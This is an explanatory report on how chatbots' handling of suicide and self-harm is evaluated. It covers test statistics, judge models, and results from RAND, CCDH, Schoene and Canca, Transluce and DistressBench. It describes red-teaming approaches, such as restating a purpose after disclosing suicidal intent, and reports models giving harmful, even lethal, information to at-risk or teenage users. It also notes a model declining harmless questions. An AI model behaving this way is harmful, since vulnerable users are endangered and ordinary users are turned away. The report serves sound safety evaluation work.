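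The simulated users' openness about their thoughts matched their personas in only 36.5% of ratings, and random guessing among the three levels would match about a third of the time. Most mismatches were only one level apart, but they matter because risk is hardest for a chatbot to recognise in a guarded user. If a model speaks openly while playing a reticent persona, a test that appears to cover hidden risk may contain little of it.

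It is also unclear what clinicians should compare a simulated user with. Belli and colleagues point out that therapists know therapy sessions best, but people usually write to chatbots more directly than they speak in therapy. Comparing the simulations with real chatbot conversations would be a better check. The team has since given the simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which appears to reduce repetition, and has increased the number of personas from 10 to 100. The validation figures may not apply to this new version. They also don't show how well the test works for adolescents, because none of the ten original personas was under 18.

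### What repeated attempts can show

A model may answer the same message safely nine times and unsafely the tenth, because the software picks each token by chance. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
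| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

A model that fails on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts. Studies of attacks sometimes count a request as successful if any of several attempts succeeds, and readers can easily mistake the resulting rate for the rate per attempt.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every request and every attempt. If half of all requests never produce an unsafe reply and the other half do so 2% of the time, the average is 1%. Repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times then has a 43% chance of producing at least one failure, rather than the 63% in the table. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

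The same formula gives the limits on clean results described earlier. If a model has no failures in 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3% at 95% confidence, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05.

In *Introducing CARE*, the journaling app company Rosebud tests models on five single-message scenarios and evaluates 50 responses from each model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had no critical failures, while GPT-5.6 Sol had two (4%). Zero failures in 50 responses is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, and two failures are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The results therefore do not show that Gemini 3 Pro Preview or Grok 4.7 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure.

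Even those ranges are too narrow, because 50 responses to five scenarios are not 50 independent tests. A model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of tests:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and r is how strongly runs of the same scenario resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If Rosebud's runs are evenly spread, m is 10, and with an assumed r of 0.5 the 50 responses are equivalent to only about 9 independent ones. Even with no observed failures, the true failure rate could then be up to 28%. With the same r, VERA-MH's 200 conversations, two per persona, are equivalent to about 133 independent ones, and with no observed failures the true rate could be up to 2.2%. Testers therefore gain more from adding new scenarios than from repeating old ones. Extra runs also do not cover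 kinds of people whom the scenarios leave out.

### Errors by the judge

Model judges are cheap, fast and consistent, but they can repeat the same mistake every time. Bentley and colleagues ran four judge models five times on the same conversations, and each model's ratings had an alpha of 0.92 or more across runs. Measured against the clinicians' majority view, the judges identified between 77% and 85% of the ratings that should have been "high potential for harm".

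A judge's mistakes affect the measured rate in both directions:

measured rate = (share of failures it catches × true rate) + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. If the true failure rate is 20%, the judge will flag 16.8% of replies, which is a low but usable estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, it will flag about 1.1%, roughly eleven times too many, and only about 1 in 13 of those flags will be correct. Judges are therefore least reliable for the rare and dangerous replies that matter most. Testers looking for such replies need people to read every flagged conversation and a sample of the others to find failures the judge missed.

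Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err 20% of the time independently, their majority errs 10.4% of the time. *AMHART*, an instrument for checking chatbots' replies to adolescents, uses three judge models in this way. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) reports that AMHART's developers checked these judges against human labels. But models trained on similar text probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit is likely smaller.

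A judge may also favour replies from its own model family. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians unusually well, at 0.92, when judging conversations with GPT-4o, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most on those conversations, which may have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues still recommend combining judges. OpenAI designed the conversations in MentalHealthBench, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results. Diario TI advises against reading the scores as independent clinical validation.

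All of these methods treat clinicians' judgments as the correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that experts rarely agree on which replies are safe. The six clinicians in the VERA-MH study reached an agreement score of 0.77, but they all worked for Spring Health, trained together on a detailed rubric and received feedback as they went along. Their agreement shows that clinicians can learn to apply this rubric consistently, though others might reject the rubric itself. Even these six were unanimous on only 75% of ratings. Their most common disagreement was between the two extremes, "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to one yes/no question can move a rating from one to the other.

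### What counts as a failure

The failure rate in the 90 VERA-MH conversations also depends heavily on how failure is defined. If only "high potential for harm" counts, 23.9% of the clinicians' ratings are failures. If "suboptimal" counts too, 57.5% are. If failure means sharing information about methods, 3.7% of the ratings on the relevant dimension are failures.

The failure rate also depends on whether testers count replies or conversations. A conversation with 20 replies, one of them unsafe, has a failure rate of 5% by reply and 100% by conversation. Counting conversations makes more sense for dangerous information, since a person needs to receive it only once. It also lets testers catch replies that are harmless individually but harmful when repeated, such as the same brief expression of sympathy after every disclosure.

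A model's average score on a broad test can hide failures on self-harm. HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical test, has 5,000 conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) classed 332 of them as mental health conversations, and only 4.5% of those, about 15, involved a suicidal crisis. A model could fail all of these and its overall score would hardly change. The paper recommends reporting results separately for each area.

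### Programming interfaces and consumer products

Most automated tests reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send it messages. Testers can run thousands of conversations this way and choose a specific version of the model. But the model may lack the standing instructions, memory of earlier chats, safety filters and helpline banners it has in an app. VERA-MH rates only the model's text, not pop-ups or any handover to a human.

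An API test can make a product look worse than it is, for instance if the app shows a helpline banner next to a reply that mentions no helpline. It can make the product look better than it is if the app's memory or personalised style affects the model in ways the test doesn't reproduce. Technical settings also affect results. Belli and colleagues had to raise the limit on reply length for the GPT-5 models, because the models used up the default limit on internal reasoning and returned nothing. A tester who overlooked this might have recorded the empty replies as failures to respond to a person in crisis, although no ChatGPT user would have seen them.

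Testing the product itself avoids these problems but is harder to repeat, because companies can change an app without notice and older models may no longer be available in it. It can also show things that an API test can't, such as whether an alert to a parent arrives. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as support for teenagers and rated the overall risk "unacceptable", although it found that they had improved at handling explicit messages about suicide and self-harm.

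Testing models through the app and through the API may give more similar results than one would expect. The research organisation Transluce compared the two using special access from three developers and found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the app. If that holds for other models, API results are a reasonable guide to what a model will write, but only a test of the app can show whether banners, alerts and handovers work.

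## What did the tests of 2025 find, and do newer models still fail them?

Three studies published in 2025 tested self-harm safeguards in different ways. In one, researchers asked chatbots questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. In another, an advocacy group sent ChatGPT requests that a troubled teenager might make. In the third, testers told six chatbots that they wanted to hurt themselves, then claimed a different purpose and kept asking for harmful information.

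Companies have since replaced the models in these tests. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran versions of all three tests, along with an older one called SimpleSafetyTests, on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each message or script was sent 100 times through the API, mostly without a system prompt, and GPT-4o was used to judge the responses. The paper is a preprint, and four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. The paper compares Ash with OpenAI's models and audits Ash's real conversations.

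### Direct answers to questions about suicide

A team led from the research institute RAND published the first test, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025). Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions on five levels of risk. Questions at the lowest level were about statistics or policy, and those at the highest asked for details that would make an attempt more likely to be fatal. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or did something else, such as declining or pointing to a helpline.

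A chatbot that weighed risk as the clinicians did would give fewer direct answers as the risk level rose. The chatbots roughly followed this pattern at the two extremes. ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and none of the three ever gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question. But the odds of a direct answer to a low-, medium- or high-risk question did not differ reliably from the odds at the lowest level. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

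Stamatis and colleagues asked the newer models the same 30 questions. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Low | 5 | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 26.6% |
| Medium | 10 | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| High | 5 | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
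| Very high | 6 | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's share of direct answers falls at each higher risk level, a gradation the RAND team had found missing. GPT-5.2's share also falls, but less steeply. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Its 13.7% at the highest risk level comes almost entirely from one question, which it answered directly in 81 of 100 runs. None of the chatbots in the original study answered any question at that level, so GPT-5.1 did worse than the older models on this question.

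A direct answer is not necessarily harmful. Two of the medium-risk questions ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and a clinician would hope for a direct answer to these. All the models gave one at least 80% of the time. GPT-5.1 directly answered a high-risk question from a person in despair in 73% of runs, but that figure includes any direct answer, whether it gave the person a reason to live or agreed that there was none.

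The same problem affects the comparison with Ash. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash adjusts its directness to risk more appropriately than the general-purpose models. It is reassuring that Ash gave no direct answers at the two highest risk levels, but it also declined to answer most of the harmless questions. Asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online, it answered directly only 25% of the time. From the lowest risk level to the highest, its rates of direct answers were 5%, 27%, 18%, 0% and 0%, which match the clinicians' ratings less closely than GPT-5's do. Ash is therefore more cautious than GPT-5, but not better at telling levels of risk apart. A company may reasonably want that caution in a mental-health product, so that it steers away from statistics about suicide and towards the person asking.

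### Requests from fictional teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened three ChatGPT accounts in July 2025, registered to 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed and suicidal, the second was fixated on losing weight, and the third wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers prepared 20 prompts for each persona and worked through them in a conversation of up to two hours with GPT-4o. If ChatGPT refused, they tried again with a simple claim about why they were asking. In the conversation about self-harm, ChatGPT gave the first reply they labelled harmful within two minutes.

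They then sent all 60 prompts through the API 20 times each. Researchers read the 1,200 replies and labelled as harmful any that could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They counted 638 harmful replies, or 53%.

This figure is an average over three topics, so it is not a failure rate for self-harm. The definition of harm is also broad, since a reply counted as harmful even if it carried a warning. The prompts range from requests for lethal information to questions that a school nurse might answer without alarm. The API test also did not reproduce the accounts or their registered ages, so for most of the 1,200 replies the model had no information about the user's age.

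The worst replies are still unacceptable. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. A warning does little for a suicidal 13-year-old if the reply then gives the harmful information. OpenAI responded that its work on refining the chatbot was ongoing.

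In the API test, all the harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 prompts. Those 36 prompts received 720 replies, of which 638 (89%) were harmful. None of the 480 replies to the other 24 prompts was harmful. GPT-4o was therefore fairly consistent about which requests it would answer, and the overall harmful rate of 53% mostly reflects how many requests of each kind the Center had put on its list.

Such consistency also makes the repetitions less informative. A split this sharp implies an r of about 0.75 or more, so by the formula given earlier for the effective number of tests, the 1,200 replies carry no more information than about 80 independent ones. If the prompts were a random sample of risky requests, the 95% range around 53% would be roughly 42% to 64%, but the researchers instead chose them to resemble harmful material already circulating online.

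ChatGPT did worse in the app than through the API. In the three long conversations in the app, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply. Sending the prompts once through the API would have produced about 32 harmful replies on average. The test's design cannot separate two possible causes of this gap. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. The conversations themselves could also explain the gap, since each prompt in the app followed many others on the same theme and the researchers pushed past refusals.

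The Center ran a second comparison after OpenAI released GPT-5. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), the Center concluded that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o, and that safe completions, the training method introduced with GPT-5, were worse than refusals at preventing unsafe output. OpenAI, however, reports that safe completions substantially improved both safety and helpfulness in its own tests.

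Both findings could be correct. OpenAI compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model, and the Center compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They may also have counted different replies as harmful. Safe completions allow partial answers, and a rater who marks any usable detail as harmful will find more failures in those than in outright refusals, even if the worst replies have become rarer.

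Stamatis and colleagues took 30 prompts from the Center's second report, ten of them on suicide and self-harm. After each reply, they sent a follow-up message giving a new purpose for the request, and the judge scored the second reply separately. These are the results for the ten self-harm prompts, with 1,000 replies per model at each stage.

| Model | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, after a changed purpose |
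|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10% |

The newer models still fail this test. All three failed more often on the prompts about eating disorders and drugs. Changing the purpose made little difference to GPT-5, but GPT-5.1's failure rate rose by ten points. Ash initially did far better than the others but lost most of its lead over GPT-5 when the purpose changed. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash without the separate safety filter used in the real product, so its figures describe the model alone.

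GPT-5.2 is the only model that appears to have become safer after the changed purpose, but that result is doubtful. For each comparison with Ash, the paper reports a chi-squared value, which grows with the gap between two rates. The values for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 match the published counts. For GPT-5.2 after the changed purpose, the counts are 230 harmful replies in 1,000 against Ash's 100, which gives a value of about 60, but the paper reports 571. With samples of this size, a value that high would require a rate of about 61% for GPT-5.2. Either the counts or the statistics must be wrong, so the 23% figure is unreliable until the authors correct the paper. The mismatch is smaller for the first-reply figure of 29%, where the reported statistic corresponds to about 32%.

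The differences between models are also based on only ten prompts. If the newer models are as consistent as GPT-4o was, GPT-5's rate of 12% means it failed on one or two of the ten, and GPT-5.1's 44% means it failed on four or five. Their answers to the RAND questions suggest they are fairly consistent. On 22 of those 30 questions, GPT-5 answered directly either in at least 90% of runs or in at most 10%. Since every model received the same ten prompts, GPT-5.1 almost certainly did worse than GPT-5 on these ten, but another ten might change the gap or even reverse the order.

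The judge also recorded whether each reply offered to produce more material. The Center had found such offers in 47% of GPT-4o's harmful replies and worried that they would encourage a teenager to continue. In the re-test, GPT-5 made an offer in 20% of first replies about self-harm and in 88% of replies after the user gave a new purpose, although its rate of harmful replies barely changed. Some of these offers may have been benign, since the judge counted any invitation to ask for further content. Still, offering more help in response to a new purpose makes it easier for a persistent user to keep going.

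The abstract gives a misleading impression of these results. It contrasts Ash with general-purpose models that produced enabling or harmful content on suicide and self-harm in 29.0% to 54.4% of cases. The lower figure is GPT-5.2's rate on the Center's prompts and leaves out the lowest rate on them, GPT-5's 12%. A reader who saw only the abstract would therefore think that every general-purpose model failed at least 29% of the time. The upper figure is GPT-5's share of direct answers across all 30 RAND questions, including four harmless ones that it answered every time.

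### A disclosure followed by another purpose

The Center's researchers sometimes changed the stated purpose to get past a refusal. Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, built their test around that change. They wrote two scripts by hand, one of nine messages about self-harm and one of eleven about suicide. In each, the user starts by disclosing an intention to harm themselves and later gives a different reason for asking. The user never takes back the disclosure, so a careful human listener would still treat them as at risk.

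Schoene and Canca tried the scripts on six chatbots in spring or summer 2025, counting the paid and free versions of ChatGPT separately.

| Chatbot | Self-harm scenario | Suicide scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, paid account | Failed | Failed |
| GPT-4o, free account | Held | Held |
| Perplexity | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| Pi | Held | Held |

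The most serious results are the two failures in the suicide scenario, where GPT-4o on the paid account and Perplexity gave detailed information and adapted it to the user. A practising doctor who reviewed the information for Schoene and Canca confirmed that it could lead to lethal harm. Such a failure in a single run is enough to show that a widely available chatbot could lose track of an explicit disclosure within a few messages, or disregard it.

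The paper is much weaker evidence of how common the problem was. Its table shows four of the six chatbots failing at least one scenario, but the text says that five of the six gave enough information to answer the user's original question. The text also says this took fewer than two turns. That conflicts with the paper's account of the individual conversations, in which GPT-4o began to comply at the third message of the suicide script and Claude only after the sixth message about self-harm.

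Part of the confusion arises because Schoene and Canca, as they acknowledge, set no quantitative threshold for failure. Claude counts as failing the self-harm scenario because its replies became more detailed, although by their own description it listed no explicit methods and never went beyond general academic information. Gemini's failure is also partial, since it gave overviews but refused to give the detailed list requested in the script. If failure means answering the user's original question, as the paper's text says, Claude would pass and the count would drop to three of six. The same conversations can therefore yield three, four or five failures.

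The contrast between the two GPT-4o accounts is only thin evidence that paying customers got a less safe product. The free account had a usage limit, and once the testers reached it, the conversation continued on ChatGPT's standard model, so some of the safe replies may have come from a different model. The results may also differ by chance, because Schoene and Canca appear to have run each script only once per chatbot. If GPT-4o failed a given scenario in half of all runs, two accounts with identical safeguards would give opposite results half the time. A single safe run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 95%.

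Schoene and Canca refined the wording of their scripts by trying it on several models and keeping what worked. They stopped some conversations early when a chatbot kept declining, and adjusted the messages slightly for others. These methods are sensible for finding a weakness, but they make the share of chatbots that failed a poor guide to how chatbots behave in ordinary use.

Stamatis and colleagues ran both scripts 100 times on each of the newer models and, for comparison, on GPT-4o. The judge decided after every turn whether the model had given enough information to answer the user's original question.

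| Model | Unsafe turns, self-harm (of 900) | Unsafe turns, suicide (of 1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 12 |
| Ash | 1 | 1 |

(For GPT-4o in the suicide scenario, the paper prints both 100% safe and 1,099 safe turns out of 1,100.)

Stamatis and colleagues call this test nearly saturated, which is true when failures are counted by turn, but the models may look worse if whole conversations are counted instead. In the suicide scenario, GPT-5.2 was unsafe in only 1.1% of turns, but those 12 turns could have been spread over anywhere from 2 to 12 of its 100 conversations. The paper also reports a p-value of 1 for the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Ash, which would mean no sign of a difference. Twelve unsafe turns against one would give a p-value of about 0.003 if the turns were independent. Although they are not independent, the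 paper is wrong to report no sign of a difference.

The re-test cannot show that newer models improved on GPT-4o, because GPT-4o, the older model, also passed both scripts almost every time. In the original 2025 study, GPT-4o on a paid account had failed both.

Different definitions of failure do not explain the change, since the information the paid account gave in 2025 would count as unsafe under either. OpenAI may have altered GPT-4o in the meantime, since Schoene and Canca told the company about the weakness before they published. The setting may also have mattered, since the original test used the ChatGPT app and the re-test used the API, where the Center had found GPT-4o somewhat safer. The scripts may also have been less effective, since several of the later messages build on earlier answers that a model would not have given if it had refused early on. The published results do not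 show which of these explanations is right.

For the same reason, passing the scripts today is weak evidence that a model will generally take a user's earlier disclosure into account. Schoene and Canca withheld their strongest prompts from publication. A test of whether the weakness remains would use new scripts with the same structure and let the simulated user respond to what the model says.

### Why the newer models pass some tests and fail others

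Tests that use the plainest requests no longer distinguish one model from another. SimpleSafetyTests, released by Vidgen and colleagues in 2023, consists of short requests that any reasonable person would recognise as unsafe. Stamatis and colleagues ran its section on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and all three GPT models gave safe replies in all 2,000 runs, while Ash failed once. GPT-5's score was already perfect, so adding a system prompt that stressed safety could not improve it.

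The 2,000 runs cover only 20 requests, each repeated 100 times, so the result is much weaker evidence about other requests. The test is still useful as a minimum requirement, since a model that failed it would clearly be unfit for release.

It is less clear how much progress the perfect scores represent. Stamatis and colleagues contrast them with GPT-4's 89% in the original study. They quote that figure alongside 70% for OpenAI's moderation tool, which classifies text and does not reply to users. The 89% may therefore measure how well GPT-4 recognised unsafe replies. If so, it is not a baseline for the safety of GPT-4's own replies.

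The Center's prompts remain difficult for the same models because many of the prompts are less explicit. Some ask for a piece of writing or an ordinary-sounding fact, and are dangerous because of who is likely to be asking and why. Similarly, in RAND's tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered the questions that mention suicide and ask outright how to make an attempt more lethal, but they often answered high-risk questions phrased as requests for statistics. Training seems to have worked best on requests whose wording makes the danger obvious.

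The models also did not improve steadily from one release to the next. GPT-5, the oldest of the three, did best on the Center's self-harm prompts and at the upper levels of the RAND scale, and GPT-5.1 did worst on both. This is surprising because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an update on 3 October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental-health experts, cut the number of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. However, OpenAI measured this with its own tests, and the update applied to the default model in ChatGPT. Stamatis and colleagues tested the models through the API, so they may never have tested the improved version.

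Their settings may also have favoured GPT-5. They left each model at its default reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before it replies. If the defaults differ between releases, part of the gap between GPT-5 and its successors comes from the settings rather than the safety training. Testing all three at the same reasoning effort, with more prompts and with human raters checking the judge, would show how much of the gap is real.

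## Where do the models of 2026 still fail on suicide and self-harm?

The re-tests of the 2025 scripts ended with GPT-5.2. Larger tests from 2026 cover many of the models released since, and their findings broadly agree. Current models seldom encourage suicide, and they usually avoid harmful replies when a person is plainly in crisis. They do worse when a user asks for help with a task that is dangerous only because of what the user has said about themselves. They also often leave out part of the help that clinicians would want a person in crisis to receive.

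### Tasks that models carry out despite signs of distress

The largest independent test comes from Transluce, the non-profit that compared chatbot apps with their APIs. For the full evaluation, published in August 2026, it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models' developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

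Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. Judge models then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are exploratory, meaning that Transluce noticed them during the work and their effect is less clear.

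Simulated users often don't write like real people. To make its own more realistic, Transluce took the unusual step of using patterns from real chats. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. Transluce had to rely on the companies for this information, but it has published a dataset of the patterns along with the transcripts, the judges' results and a template of its legal agreements with the developers.

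Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users to human support significantly more often than older models did. The newest models also reinforced delusions and mania less often, in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because the companies had already removed them from their apps, so the improvement that app users experienced may have been larger or smaller.

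"Almost no instances" is also consistent with a low but nonzero failure rate. If Transluce spread its conversations evenly, each variant had about four with each simulated user, or roughly 630 in total. Assuming r is 0.5 in the earlier formula for the effective number of tests, those 630 conversations are equivalent to about 250 independent tests. A variant with no failures could therefore still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.2% with users of this kind. The limit would be higher for suicide alone, because some of the simulated users were used to test psychosis or mania.

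Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Transluce reports that recent models still help with creative writing even when details suggest that it is about the user's own suicide. The few cases in which models still helped someone prepare for death tended to take a similar form. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting distress in such requests, and that a friend had shown her fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing for them. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations.

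These requests are hard to handle because a novelist might ask for the same thing. Transluce calls the creative-writing behaviour a grey area. Refusing all writing about suicide would turn away people with good reasons to ask, including some who write about painful experiences to cope with them. A better response to signs of distress would be to set the task aside and ask whether the user is safe. This would give a person in danger a chance to talk and would be only a small inconvenience to a novelist.

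Some replies encourage the user to seek support and then supply harmful material anyway. Axios describes this as an improvement on older systems, which more often produced harmful content without expressing concern. These replies are harder to score because they pass a check for mention of a helpline but fail a check for harmful content. Transluce scored each behaviour separately, which records both.

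Improvement has also been uneven across developers. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Chinese models did worse overall in the evaluation, reinforcing delusional thinking more often and rarely directing users to human support. A model can therefore avoid encouraging suicide and still do little to connect a suicidal person with help.

### Distress recognised, help incomplete

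*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI test that Nix reported on for TIME in October 2026, measures this second weakness. In 35% of conversations, the model recognised the crisis but missed at least one of the steps towards help that a clinician had specified. In most of these conversations, the model still offered some route to human help, so UA.News overstated the problem when it reported that models recognised the distress but offered no useful resource in 35% of dialogues.

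Each of the 718 conversations has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes/no criteria. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from clinicians' notes, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 new ones. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score of a reply is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

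If a reply meets criteria with weights of 20 and 15 and misses one with a weight of 15, it scores 35 out of 50, or 70%. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, averaged 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric and the models could not. Their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but it doesn't show that a clinician in a live conversation would score that high.

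The table breaks the results down into seven areas. The best score in each row may come from a different model.

| Area | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Engages with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifies the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
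| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do best where they only have to avoid something and worst where they have to act. Several were compassionate in more than 85% of cases but took the calming steps that the clinicians wanted in less than half. The VERA-MH validation, which used older models and a different rubric, found the same imbalance. Because the two tests used different conversations, criteria and judges, the gap is unlikely to come from the design of either one.

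More urgent situations did not lead to better replies. Average scores ranged only from 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves to 71.9% for users already doing so. Scores for users under 18 and adults were also almost the same, at 70.7% and 71.0%. This is weak evidence about whether models adapt to young people, because the rubrics for minors required much the same resources as those for adults.

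A safety filter can make matters worse. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a filter responding to the wrong signal. It gave these empty responses in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would score every empty response as a success, even when a person in growing distress had received no reply.

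The ranking of models is less reliable than the overall pattern. The top three models are all Meta's, and Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the three judges, although it came last as a target model. A panel of three different judges produced almost the same ranking, so favouritism by the judges probably doesn't explain Meta's lead. Reply length matters more. The top model's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the model fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line or working through a safety plan takes words, but a person in crisis may also struggle to read a 747-word reply.

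### A vendor's benchmark

Mpathic, which sells safety services to AI companies and works with leading laboratories, released its own benchmark, mPACT, in May 2026. The company has a commercial interest in convincing laboratories that its tests are needed, but its findings resemble those of the other tests. The press release *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) reports that leading models generally avoided harmful responses and often recognised distress that users had not stated directly, but were less consistent in giving the support that clinicians would expect.

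On suicide risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score, and GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm. GeekWire reported that evaluators found GPT-5.2 not always proactive enough. Which of the two is better for a buyer therefore depends on whether they care more about avoiding dangerous replies or about active support.

Mpathic also placed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the top performers on suicide risk, but Transluce lists Gemini 2.5 among the older models that often reinforced delusions and mania. Both results may be right, because they cover different conditions and perhaps different versions of Gemini 2.5. A model can apparently score well on suicide risk and still fail seriously with other users in crisis. All three of these models now have successors, so Mpathic's ranking is already a poor guide to the models people use now.

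### Developers' own results

OpenAI has moved towards the same kinds of test. The safety report for its latest models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), has sections on MentalHealthBench and on mental-health conversations with adversarial simulated users. It separately covers jailbreaks over several turns and replies to users under 18. Transluce's evaluation included no model released after July 2026, so it cannot confirm or contradict OpenAI's results for these models.

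OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on crises, leaving a gap in what was known about everyday conversations. More than half of MentalHealthBench's conversations are therefore about problems that are not acute. Specialists assigned each good or bad behaviour between −10 and 10 points, so a harmful element can cancel out helpful ones. This works for replies that pair a referral with dangerous assistance, provided the penalty is large enough. If a referral earned 8 points and the harmful part lost only 5, the reply would still have a positive score.

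OpenAI's researchers found that models have improved but still have difficulty asking for the right context and judging urgency, according to Diario TI. This fits the flat scores in DistressBench, where replies were hardly any better for people already acting on an intention to harm themselves. It also helps explain the results on the writing tasks in Transluce's evaluation, since a model that asks no questions is unlikely to learn who the writing is about. MentalHealthBench doesn't cover topics in proportion to how often they come up in ChatGPT, so a score on it doesn't measure the share of ChatGPT's replies that are good.

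### Longer conversations and deliberate attacks

In SIM-VAIL (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with particular psychological vulnerabilities, and rated the replies on several dimensions of risk. Risk built up over successive turns and differed between models.

DistressBench gives weaker evidence of a decline over turns. Models averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% in multi-turn conversations, nearly all of which had three user messages. The longer conversations may simply have been harder, or their rubrics more demanding. Rein and colleagues tried to measure how replies changed from turn to turn but withdrew the analysis because clinicians who labelled individual turns agreed barely more often than chance. The decline that Judd and colleagues found was in one model only. Models may therefore give less complete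 help as a conversation continues, but these two studies do not establish this for current models in general.

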